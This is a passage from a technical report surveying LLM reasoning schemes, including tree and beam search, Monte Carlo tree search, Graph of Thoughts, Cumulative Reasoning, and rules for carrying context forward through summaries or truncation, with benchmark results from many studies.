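Running the query improved both methods' results far more than switching to a tree did. Even with an evaluator that was 90% accurate, the tree did not beat best-of-n. One possible reason is that the simulated errors were random, while a real evaluator keeps making the same mistakes. The researchers examined 28 questions that best-of-n got right and the tree got wrong with the fine-tuned evaluator. In 17 of them, the evaluator had scored a wrong query above a right one. In the other 11, the search ended without finding a right query.

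Tree search was also slow. On a harder set of database questions, it took 263 seconds per question with the improved GPT-3.5 evaluator, compared with 18 for best-of-n. It spent most of that time completing each partial query before evaluation, because the models had struggled to judge unfinished ones.

More search can make a weak evaluator's mistakes worse, as with best-of-n. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that guided search beat repeated sampling when both used few samples, but fell behind as the number grew. A wider search helps somewhat. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that a search that keeps a single state can fail because of one overrated state, while a search that keeps w states fails only if w such errors coincide. The risk is greater with a weak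 generator because most of its candidates are bad, and any of them may be overrated.

The evaluator isn't always the main weakness, however. On the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 only as the evaluator lowered the success rate from 74% to 64%, while replacing it only as the generator lowered the rate to 31%. Seeing that three numbers are too large or too small to make 24 is easier than proposing a useful equation. The evaluators in these studies are also old. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo could already tell right from wrong programs for GSM8K problems 93.8% of the time, although it managed only about 76% on database queries.

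### Letting a program search

If a task has exact rules, an ordinary program can do the search. With four numbers and four operations, there are only 1,152 ways to play a Game of 24, as *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) notes, so a program that tries them all will find a solution if one exists. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) counts an average of 3,698 states per puzzle in the whole tree and finds that a simple rule can prune 88.2% of them. A computer can easily search either number of possibilities, and the program needs no evaluator because it can check each result exactly.

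A language model can still shorten such a search. In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, the model chooses which earlier state to explore next. This method solved all 100 hard puzzles and needed 70.8% fewer steps on average than a plain depth-first search. But each of its steps calls a model, while a program's step is a single calculation, so the reduction has little practical value here.

Yao and colleagues used puzzles to study the method, although nobody needs a language model to solve them. They also mention LLM+P, which hands the planning to a conventional planning program. Tree of Thoughts has the advantage of being able to search over things no program can list or check, such as plans for an essay, but the evaluator's judgement is also hardest to verify in those cases. Tasks such as programming fall in between, because the model has to propose the steps but a program can test many of the results.

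### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search scores a partial solution by trying out ways to complete it. It repeats four stages, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, describe as follows:

1. Selection. The program follows promising branches down from the root.
2. Expansion. It adds a new state at the end of that path.
3. Simulation. It estimates the outcome from the new state, for instance by having the model finish the solution and scoring the answer.
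4. Backpropagation. It updates the average score and the number of visits for every branch on the path.

A standard rule for the first stage, called UCT, picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(log(N + 1) / n)

Here Q is the branch's average score, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose N = 10 and c = 0.5. A branch with an average of 0.6 after eight visits gets 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87, and a branch with an average of 0.5 after two visits gets 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04. The program picks the second branch because its total is higher, which reflects the greater uncertainty of an average based on only two visits. Unlike breadth-first search, this method can return to a neglected branch later.

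The estimates need many trials before they become useful. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested one version with two small Llama models. The larger model completed no solution for 74% of MATH-500 problems with a budget of 3,000 tokens per problem, and for 31% with 10,000 tokens.

They also tested a method that uses less compute, which treats similar branches as duplicates and permanently discards one of them. It reached answers sooner but often ran out of states to explore. It used about 2,000 tokens per problem whether the budget was 3,000 or 10,000. With the smaller model on GSM8K, 1,308 of the 1,319 searches ended because no states were left, and accuracy was only 24%.

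Zhang and colleagues handle similar branches without deleting them. Ordinary visit counts treat two wordings of the same strategy as unrelated, so the search keeps giving familiar ideas the bonus meant for new ones. They train a small extra layer on the model's internal representations to estimate how familiar a branch is, and use this estimate instead of the visit count.

The tests covered five mathematics contests and used models trained with this method. Qwen3-4B averaged 54.0% with single samples, 63.8% with ordinary tree search and 66.5% with the new counts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 24.3%, 29.0% and 32.8%. The search had no access to true answers, so the program rewarded solutions that agreed with the most common answer so far. Part of the gain over single samples may therefore come from voting. The gain from changing the counts is easier to interpret because the model and the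 reward stayed the same.

A larger token budget does not always make tree search more accurate. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that the accuracy of a search modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing system, levelled off and then fell on GSM8K as the budget grew. Accuracy kept rising when the search divided its budget among the branches differently.

### Guided beam search

Beam search is breadth-first search over pieces of text, which may be single tokens or longer chunks. The program extends several partial replies, scores them and keeps the best few. The basic version scores text by the probability that the model gives it, while guided versions use a reward model or another signal of quality.

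*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses when beam search beats drawing complete replies. When each step has an even chance of being right, as in the ten-step example above, the number of complete replies needed doubles with each added step. Beam search avoids this exponential growth, but only if the right partial reply is always clearly more probable than every wrong one of the same length. Without that condition, a search that keeps a single reply can lose the right one at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

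The model's own probabilities are an unreliable guide for the search. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested four small models in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*. Basic beam search scored higher than single low-temperature samples for three of the models on MATH-500, but lower for all four on GPQA's science questions.

Their own method adds a second signal to the score. It compares the probability of a partial reply after two prompts, one introducing an example of "excellent reasoning" and the other "wrong reasoning". With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 50.8% for low-temperature samples, 57.0% for basic beam search and 64.0% for the new method with a strong weight on the new signal. On GPQA, the same weight gave 23.5%, below the 28.8% of low-temperature samples. A weaker weight gave 61.0% on MATH-500 and 31.3% on GPQA, so a developer would need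 to tune the weight for each kind of task. The researchers did not compare the method with a vote among complete replies, which is another way to use the extra computation.

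## Graph of thoughts: merging, looping and free dependencies

A tree search can abandon a branch, but it can't combine results from two branches. In a graph of thoughts, a thought can have several parents, so it can draw on results from different branches. In the bus report, for example, the recommendation depends on both the costs section and the routes section, neither of which depends on the other.

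In *Graph of Thoughts*, Besta and colleagues argued that people working on a new idea often go back to a line of reasoning they had dropped and combine it with the current one, which a tree doesn't allow.

### Operations, plan and record

The scheme uses five main operations:

- Generate. The model makes one or more new thoughts from an existing one, with an arrow from the old thought to each new one.
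- Merge. The model makes one new thought from several, with an arrow from each of them.
- Refine. The model improves an existing thought.
- Score. An evaluator gives a thought a number. It can take the rest of the graph into account, for instance by comparing the thought with its rivals.
- Keep best. The program passes on the thoughts with the highest scores.

In the notation of *Graph of Thoughts*, an operation adds a set of thoughts V⁺ and a set of arrows E⁺ to the graph. Merging the thoughts v₁, …, vₖ into a new thought w adds

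V⁺ = {w}, E⁺ = {(v₁, w), …, (vₖ, w)}

An operation can also delete thoughts, which saves room in the context.

The developer writes a fixed plan of operations before the run. During the run, the program keeps a separate record of every thought, its score and the operations completed so far. For example, if the plan is to sort each half of a list five times and keep the best result, the record would contain ten sorted halves with their scores. One part of the software turns each operation into a prompt, and another extracts the new thought from the model's reply.

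### Merge sorting step by step

The main test in *Graph of Thoughts* was to sort a list of digits from 0 to 9, with repeats. The models of the time could not do this reliably for long lists, because they lost track of how many copies of each digit there were. Merge sorting divides the list, sorts the parts and joins them. Take the list 7, 2, 5, 2, 9, 1, 5, 0:

1. Split it into 7, 2, 5, 2 and 9, 1, 5, 0.
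2. Sort each half, which gives 2, 2, 5, 7 and 0, 1, 5, 9.
3. Merge the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two first numbers. This gives 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 7, 9.

The error score of a sorted list is X + Y, and a correct list scores 0. X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Y is the sum, over the ten digits, of the difference between the number of copies in the input and in the output. If the model returned 0, 1, 2, 5, 7, 5, 9, then X would be 1 because a 7 comes directly before a 5, and Y would be 1 because one of the input's 2s is missing, so the error score would be 2.

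Besta and colleagues published a complete run on 32 digits. After the split, the plan was to make several attempts at each step and keep the one with the lowest error score.

| Step | Attempts | Fully correct attempts | Errors in the attempt kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the list in two | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort the first half | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort the second half | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge the halves | 10 | 0 | 1 |
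| Repair the merged list | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The final list was correct, but that result depended heavily on the scoring. For each half, the four wrong attempts were identical, so a vote would have returned the wrong list both times. Eight of the ten repairs left the list with more errors. In the one successful repair, the model wrote that the list was missing eleven digits, although it lacked only a single 1, and then gave the right answer.

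In the code that Besta and colleagues released, an ordinary program computes the error score. To find Y, it has to count how often each digit occurs in the input, and those counts are enough to write out the sorted list. Sorting is therefore useful as an experiment, but it doesn't require a graph of thoughts.

### Results with GPT-3.5

Besta and colleagues ran the experiments on GPT-3.5 because of their budget. They used 100 inputs for each of three tasks and 50 for a fourth, and compared the graph with direct answers, single chains and two trees. One tree had more attempts per round, while the other had fewer attempts over more rounds and usually cost less.

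With 128 numbers to sort, the graph's median error was about 62% lower than the more expensive tree's, and the graph cost over 31% less. Its advantage in median error over the cheaper tree grew with the length of the list, from negligible at 32 numbers to about 61% at 64 and about 69% at 128. With 64 numbers, the graph's median error was about 65% lower than a single chain's and 83% lower than a direct answer's, but the graph cost far more than either. The comparison with single chains therefore doesn't show which method would do better on the same budget.

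Fricke and colleagues later repeated the sorting test with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 lists of 128 numbers. The graph averaged 12.7 mistakes per list, or about one for every ten numbers, compared with 18.4 for the tree, and it again cost less. The 31% reduction in mistakes was half that in the original test, though the original compared medians and the settings may have differed.

The other three tasks followed similar plans:

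- Set intersection. The model splits one of two sets, finds which members of each part also belong to the other set, and merges the results.
- Keyword counting. The model counts how often a text names each country, passage by passage, and then adds up the counts.
- Document merging. The model combines several overlapping confidentiality agreements into one, keeping as much information as possible without repetition.

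Besta and colleagues report better results for the graph than for the other methods in all four tasks. Splitting a task added overhead because every call repeated the instructions and worked examples. In keyword counting, they reduced this overhead by shortening the examples to suit the shorter passages.

Document merging is the only one of the four tasks that resembles ordinary writing. In the plan Fricke and colleagues describe, the model writes several merged versions of four agreements, combines the best into new versions, and refines the best of those. This is closer to combining drafts than to splitting a task, because each first draft already covers all four agreements. The model also scored the results, with up to ten points for avoiding repetition and ten for keeping information. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two, which penalises imbalance. A document with 10 for keeping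 information and 4 for avoiding repetition gets 5.7, while the ordinary average would be 7. GPT-3.5 was rating its own documents, so the scores are weak evidence that a lawyer would prefer them.

### Splitting or merging?

In the sorting experiment often cited as evidence that graphs are better than trees, only the graph split the list. Weights & Biases' *Chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought, and graph-of-thought* shows code for both schemes with 32 numbers. In the tree, the model makes 20 attempts at sorting the whole list, the program keeps the best, and the model makes 20 more attempts from there. Fricke and colleagues' tree does the same with 128 numbers, while their graph divides the list into eight short ones. Each call in the graph was therefore easier for the model, which may explain most of the gain. Besta and colleagues attribute the graph's advantage to splitting the task, solving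 the parts and merging the results.

A tree could also have split the list, because a state in Tree of Thoughts contains every earlier thought on its path. One path could sort the first sixteen numbers, then the next sixteen, and then merge the two lists, with several attempts at each step. This would take longer than the graph, because the sorts would happen one after another. But comparing the two would show whether separate branches make the result more accurate or only faster.

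A model can even split a task within a single reply. The keyword-counting prompt has the model divide its passage into paragraphs, count the countries in each and add up the counts. For sorting, a chain with similar instructions would have been a stronger baseline than one without them.

Besta and colleagues also left out their results for self-consistency, saying these added no relevant insight. They use the term for sampling several chains and returning the one with the best score, which this report calls best-of-n. The omission matters less because the first round of the tree is already a best-of-20. Still, a best-of-n run with the same budget as the graph would have shown how much the later rounds and merges contributed.

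The scores were also unusually reliable. For set intersection and keyword counting, the program compared each attempt with the correct result, and for sorting it counted the digits. The tree used the same scoring for sorting, so this doesn't by itself favour the graph, but it does limit how far the results apply to tasks without an exact check. If the evaluator in the 32-digit run had not detected a missing 1, the merge would probably have started from a faulty half.

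The developers designed each graph by hand. They knew that merge sort works, chose the number of parts and attempts, and wrote a prompt for each step. GPT-3.5 only carried out the plan, so the experiments don't test whether a model could find a good graph for a new problem.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for graphs, based on latency and volume. Latency is the number of steps that must happen one after another to reach the final thought. The volume of a thought is the number of earlier thoughts connected to it by a path of arrows. A scheme with low latency is fast if its calls run in parallel, and a large volume means the final thought can draw on more of the earlier work.

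The table compares four structures, three of which contain 46 thoughts. The starting thought counts as one of them.

| Structure | Thoughts | Latency | Volume of a final thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| Three chains from one root | 46 | 15 | 15 |
| Binary tree joined to its mirror image | 46 | 8 | 45 |
| Binary tree | 31 | 4 | 4 |

The number of thoughts in the binary tree doubles at each level, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. Each thought at the bottom has only the four thoughts on its path from the root as predecessors. The mirror image shares the bottom row and merges the thoughts in pairs, which adds 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 more. The joined structure takes four steps to split the task and four to merge the results, and its last thought has all 45 others as predecessors.

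For N thoughts and a branching factor of k, Besta and colleagues give both latency and volume as N for one chain and N/k for k chains. For a tree, both are about log_k N. The double tree also has a latency of log_k N, but its volume is N. These figures are approximate and leave out, for example, the factor of two for splitting and then merging.

A single wide merge scores better than the double tree by these measures. One root, 44 separate thoughts and one merge also make 46 thoughts, with a latency of 2 and a volume of 45. This structure scores better because the measures count every thought as taking the same time, whether the model reads two texts to make it or 44. In practice, a model is slower and makes more mistakes when the context is long. Merging in pairs keeps each call short but takes more steps.

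Volume also counts thoughts that could have influenced the result, even if the model didn't use them. The last call in the double tree reads only two thoughts, so the other 43 can affect it only through those two. The parts may leave out information the merge needs, as in the earlier example of finding a list's second-smallest number. A model can also ignore one of the texts it was told to merge.

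A chain in a single reply also has a volume of 45, but the model can read all 45 earlier thoughts directly while it writes the last one. Structures with equal volume can therefore give the final step very different access to earlier work.

### Is a vote a merge?

Self-consistency is hard to classify because its result depends on several chains. If the vote counts as a thought, three chains with a vote at the end have 47 thoughts, a latency of 16 and a volume of 46. If it doesn't, the volume of a final thought is 15, and self-consistency appears to use only a third of the work instead of all of it.

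A vote is better treated as a selection than as a merge, because it returns an answer that one of the chains already contains, while a merge makes a new thought. Coverage therefore limits a vote but not a merge. Besta and colleagues likewise class self-consistency as a tree in their survey. Best-of-n and picking the most typical draft are selections for the same reason, even when a model reads all the drafts to choose.

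A program can merge thoughts without using a model. In Branch-Solve-Merge, separate calls score an answer on different criteria, and a program adds up the scores. This is a merge because the total is a new result that depends on every call. Skeleton-of-Thought is a less clear case. A program joins the expanded points into a new, complete text, but no model reads all the points. The survey classifies the scheme as a tree, but it becomes a graph if the complete text counts as a thought, for instance because a later call edits it.

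In Fricke and colleagues' execution graph, every chain has an arrow to the vote because the program has to wait for all the answers, but their reasoning graph is still a tree.

### Is a revision a loop?

Drawing each version as a new node records what happened better than drawing the revision as a loop. With a loop, ten rounds of revision would add nothing to the latency measured on the graph, even though each round has to wait for the one before. The old version would also disappear from the record, so nobody could see what the revision changed.

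Loops still make sense in a plan. An instruction such as "repair the list until its error score is 0" is written as a loop because the developer doesn't know how many rounds the repair will take. When the program carries out the plan, each round adds a new version of the list to the record.

In self-refinement, the model reads both the draft and the criticism when it rewrites, so the new version has two parents. By a strict definition, this makes the structure a graph. But the criticism came from the draft, so the work still follows a single line from draft to criticism to revision, and the extra arrow from draft to revision only skips the criticism.

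A more useful test of whether a structure needs a graph is whether some thought draws on two others, neither of which led to the other. A call that combines two independent drafts passes this test, as does the Game of 24 solution in which the model multiplies the results of two separate subtractions. Self-refinement and least-to-most prompting don't pass, so both are chains, even though their later calls read many earlier thoughts.

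### Cumulative Reasoning

In Graph of Thoughts, the plan sets out which thoughts to merge. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the graph one checked step at a time. It uses three roles, which can all be the same model with different prompts. A proposer suggests a new step, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and a reporter decides when there is enough to answer the question. Later steps can use any combination of the accepted ones. A program, such as a Python interpreter, can replace the verifier.

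One of their examples gives these premises: all monkeys are mammals, every animal is a monkey or a bird, all birds can fly, and anything that can fly has wings. Rock is an animal but not a mammal. The question is whether Rock has wings. The first step is to deduce that Rock is not a monkey. Together with the premise that every animal is a monkey or a bird, this shows that Rock is a bird. Rock can therefore fly, so it has wings.

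On 534 logic problems of this kind, GPT-4 scored 87.5% with Cumulative Reasoning and 85.0% with a vote among 16 chains. After Zhang and colleagues removed 74 faulty problems, the scores were 98.0% and 96.1%, or 9 and 18 wrong answers.

Much of the benefit may come from checking the steps rather than from the graph. With GPT-3.5, Cumulative Reasoning scored 73.0%, compared with 64.6% for a single chain. Without its verifier, it scored 64.2%, slightly below the chain. But the verifier added only 1.5 points when the method did not pick premises at random for each proposal, as the full version does.

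In the Game of 24, Cumulative Reasoning solved 84% to 98% of the puzzles, depending on how many branches it ran in parallel, while Tree of Thoughts solved 74%. It visited about 12 to 15 states per puzzle, compared with 62 for Tree of Thoughts. But each new state came from a single earlier one, so the searches were trees and provide no evidence about merging. Cumulative Reasoning could also return to any earlier state and stopped as soon as it found a solution, while Tree of Thoughts permanently discarded states at each level. The number of states also understates the work, because the survey by Besta and colleagues shows that proposing and checking each step takes several calls. According to the survey, the program also lists dead ends as "forbidden steps" in later prompts, so failed attempts help guide the search.

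Zhang and colleagues also prove that Cumulative Reasoning is at least as likely as Tree of Thoughts to reach the right answer. The proof assumes that the verifier is nearly perfect and that a model with more verified steps in its context is at least as likely to get the next step right. The second assumption is most of what the proof needs to establish, and in practice extra text can distract a model even when all of it is true.

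### Diagram of Thought

*On the Diagram of Thought* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2024) proposes training one model to write the whole graph in a single reply, instead of using separate calls. Special markers set whether the model proposes a claim, criticises one or summarises. The model numbers each thought and states which earlier thoughts it depends on. A small program checks the format as the model writes and only allows arrows from lower-numbered thoughts to higher-numbered ones, so the graph can't contain loops. If the model rejects a claim when criticising it, the repaired claim is added as a new thought with an arrow from the criticism.

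The summary is supposed to use only claims that have passed criticism. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematics, it corresponds to the statement that all the selected claims are true. Zhang and colleagues prove that this statement is consistent if the selected claims are compatible. The proof applies to the formal record of the claims, so it doesn't guarantee that the prose in the reply is correct. The worked examples are small, such as deciding whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger and counting the letter r in "strawberry".

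This approach removes some of the guesswork from drawing a graph of a single reply, because the model lists the dependencies itself. That list may not match what influenced the text. The rejected claims also remain in the context, so they can still influence the summary even if the model doesn't list them.

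## What each call sees and what is carried forward

When a scheme uses several calls, a program assembles the context for each one and can leave out text, such as a rejected claim. The scheme's context rule specifies what the program includes. Besta and colleagues describe a call in five steps, and the rule covers the two that update the context, one before the model runs and one after.

Schemes with the same name can differ in what they carry forward. In the original Self-Refine, the model reads every earlier version and criticism when it revises. In the version that Rance and colleagues tested, it reads only the latest answer and a criticism of it.

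| What a call reads | Where the rule is used | Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | One chain, refinement with history | Old text does no harm. | A wrong total from step 3 turns up again in step 9. |
| Only the original task | Independent samples | No attempt needs what another attempt found. | Ten samples follow the same dead end. |
| Only the latest version | Refinement without history | The latest version contains everything worth keeping. | Round 3 restores a false sentence that round 1 removed. |
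| Only a parsed state | Tree search | The state contains all that later steps need. | In the Game of 24, the numbers 4 and 6 are enough to finish the puzzle but not to write out the full equation. |
| Selected parents | Merges in a graph | Whoever chose the parents knew which thoughts matter. | The bus report's recommendation is based on costs and routes, and overlooks that the depot can't charge the buses. |
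| A summary | Long reasoning in stages | The summary's author can tell what later steps will need. | The summary says that no solution exists, but leaves out the faulty argument for this. |

The rules that shorten the history all depend on the short version being sufficient. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, write this condition as π(· | S) ≈ π(· | C), where C is the full context, S is the much shorter state, and π is the model's distribution over what comes next. The model should continue from the state much as it would have continued from the full context. This is a good target only while the model still works well with the full context, because otherwise the state would preserve the model's mistakes too.

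### Accuracy in long contexts

Keeping everything avoids the risk of losing something important, but models get less accurate as the context grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median drop in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, and only one model did not get worse. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 42% to 54%.

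*ATLAS* (2026) extended the comparison to a million tokens. Several models scored over 40% lower on retrieval and question answering than they had at 128,000 tokens, while code understanding declined less. Eleven of the fifteen models with a reasoning mode lost less than 25% of their overall score, while models without one lost 20% to 60%.

Researchers disagree about whether length itself causes the decline. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. It also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question. But in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), neutral filler text did no harm in retrieval tasks, and most of the length-dependent loss came from passages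 that competed with the right one.

The two results are compatible if length interferes more with using a fact than with finding it. In related work, *RecaLLM* (2026) found that models retrieved facts from their context much less accurately after solving a maths problem than when asked directly. They often got the value wrong even when given the correct key to look up.

Reasoning schemes often leave competing text in the context. For example, a refinement loop that keeps ten versions of a budget leaves nine outdated totals that closely resemble the current one. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* cites earlier work that tested this situation by having a model recall the latest value of an item that kept changing. Accuracy fell towards zero as old values accumulated.

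### A model's own earlier errors

A history that contains errors harms a model's later answers more than an error-free history of the same length would. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

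All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of errors by replacing the model's past answers with invented ones, choosing what share were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

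With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the large models too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

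The effect disappeared in Qwen3's reasoning mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The context did not include the chains of thought from earlier turns, and the new chains did not refer to the earlier answers.

Errors within a single long chain are harder to escape. *FoE* (2026) describes how reasoning models reuse a wrong value or assumption, which leads to further errors. Correcting one of these further errors usually doesn't stop the process while the original error remains, and many later "corrections" change only the wording. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.1% of steps that followed a right one. Part of that gap may arise because harder problems produce more errors throughout.

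*The Cost of Failure* (2026) controls for task difficulty by comparing matched runs of an agent in ALFWorld, a household text game. Inserting failed actions and their error messages into the history lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points. The text of a failed action affects later decisions even when the action leaves the game unchanged.

In the running-total task, the fewer recent turns Sinha and colleagues kept in the context, the longer Gemma3 12B stayed accurate. Removing old turns works here because the next step needs only the latest total and the dictionary. Telling models to recheck the whole history at every turn gave mixed results, because the checks filled the context and sometimes contained new errors.

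### Selecting the facts for each step

Selection-Inference, which Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins proposed in 2022, was an early scheme that limited what each step could read. One call selects a few facts from the context. A second call reads only those facts and infers a new one, which the program adds to the context before the cycle repeats. In the earlier puzzle about Rock, the first call might select "Rock is a bird" and "all birds can fly", and the second would conclude that Rock can fly.

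With this scheme, a model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled its score with ordinary prompting on a set of ten logic tasks, and beat a model with 280 billion parameters. Irrelevant facts can't affect the second call, but that call also can't recover a fact that the first one failed to select.

### Carrying only the end of the chain

The simplest way to shorten a long chain of thought is to cut it at intervals and keep the last part. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a small reasoning model to work this way. The name refers to Markov processes, in which the future depends only on the current state. Their method, Delethink, works as follows:

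1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The program clears the context and keeps the question, the first 100 tokens of the chain (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 or so.
3. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the program clears the context again.

Five such chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model can learn to write, near the end of each chunk, whatever it will need later.

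The Delethink model matched or beat a model trained in the ordinary way with a 24,000-token chain on three mathematics contests. When allowed more tokens at test time, the ordinary model stopped improving near its training length, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens.

Shorter contexts also save computation. A transformer compares each new token with every earlier token in the context, so a chain of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, or about 4.6 billion for 96,000 tokens. Delethink covers the same length in 23 chunks of about 32 million comparisons each, or 0.74 billion in total. The overall saving is smaller because other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to the number of tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with chains averaging 94,000 tokens would take one H100 chip 27 months without Delethink and 7 months with it.

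Some larger models can work this way without further training. GPT-OSS-120B almost matched its ordinary scores with 16,000-token chunks but did worse with 8,000-token chunks. The method is weakest when the solution depends on many earlier results. On 7×7 crosswords, models did about as well as with a full chain, but they did worse on 14×14 grids, where the words already filled in may not fit in the carried text.

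Cao and Xie found a similar weakness in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 37.5% of the puzzles with one uninterrupted chain and 35.7% with Delethink's rule. The text carried forward often left out where the marked squares were.

### Replacing the history with a summary

A summary can preserve an early fact that does not reappear at the end of the chain. In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason for up to about 4,000 tokens, write a summary, and continue from only the question and the summary. They made the training data by cutting up existing chains of thought and having a Llama model summarise the reasoning so far at each cut.

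With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 32.9% for ordinary long chains to 44.0% on the 2024 AIME contest, and from 43.9% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. Larger models gained less, and the average for Qwen2.5-14B barely changed, at 82.1% and 82.2%.

Training made a difference. When Yan and colleagues only prompted a smaller model to work from summaries, its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 26.9% on AIME but fell from 34.7% to 26.8% on GPQA. When a much larger model wrote the summaries, the GPQA score rose only to 31.9%. A successor, *InftyThink+* (2026), trains the whole process with reinforcement learning. A separate model given its summaries got more answers right with those from later rounds.

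In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the model makes a whole attempt at the problem, summarises that attempt together with the previous summary, discards the reasoning and tries again with the new summary. The new attempt can extend the old one, check it or start afresh. The method relies on models being better at summarising an attempt, and at solving the problem with that summary, than at solving it from scratch. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a budget of 16,000 tokens scored 40% on the November 2025 HMMT contest at that budget, and nearly 70% with about 500,000 tokens.

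Cao and Xie compared several rules for choosing what text to carry forward. A small reasoning model had to solve 64 separate multiplications, such as a three-digit number times a two-digit one, in order. Every 2,048 tokens, the program replaced the model's reasoning with at most 256 tokens of carried text.

| Text carried across each cut | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
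| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| The first 100 tokens and the last 156 | 70.7% |
| A summary from an untrained summariser and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A summary from a trained summariser and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A note, written by a fixed rule, of which problems were done | 87.5% |

When the context was not cut, accuracy on the last few problems fell below 5%, although they were no harder than the first. The task favours short contexts because the model needs nothing from earlier problems except its place in the list. Even so, the untrained summariser often failed to record that place. In one run it restated the current multiplication as a complete question, so the model solved it and stopped. Only 51.8% of the untrained summaries showed which problems were done, compared with 90.0% of the trained ones.

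The training doesn't require correct answers. Cao and Xie record how the model continues from the full text, then reward summaries if the model still gives those continuations a high probability when it sees the summary instead. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.4% with one chain, 59.6% with untrained summaries and 61.1% with trained ones. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, untrained summaries lowered the score from 45.2% with one chain to 34.2%, while the model scored 46.1% with trained ones.

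The 512-token limit also cut off between 42% and 69% of the untrained summaries, depending on the task. But a summariser trained only to stay within the limit lowered AIME accuracy to 48.1%, while one trained on the full reward reached 59.3% in the same comparison.

A summary can also pass on a mistake as fact. When Cao and Xie ran Reasoning Cache on Futoshiki, one attempt sometimes passed the next a false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution. Rance and colleagues' results suggest that summaries don't keep a loop from getting stuck either. Averaged over their models and problem sets, 44% of Reasoning Cache runs reached an attractor within four versions, compared with 45% for Self-Refine and 73% for recursive self-aggregation, where each call reads several earlier answers.

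### Keeping the text outside the context

Summaries work badly when the answer depends on nearly every line of a long text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) instead keeps the text as a variable in a Python session. The main model first receives only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for accessing it. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls a model on the pieces. The results become new variables, and only a short extract of any printed output enters the main model's context.

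Because the calls come from code, a three-line loop can send thousands of them without the main model having to write each request or read each reply. The table shows scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces. In the last column, the calls on the pieces can also split their own input the same way, up to three levels deep.

| Task (input length in tokens) | One call | Repeated summaries | Recursive, one level | Recursive, three levels |
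|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus: answer from a few of 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | 0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG: classify and count most entries (131,000) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: compare most pairs of entries (32,000) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The first row shows a 0 only because the documents didn't fit in GPT-5's context. The summaries are a weak baseline because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote them, to save money. The OOLONG figures come from 50 questions and the pairs figures from 20. Still, the gap on pairs is too large to be due to chance, and that input fit easily in GPT-5's context.

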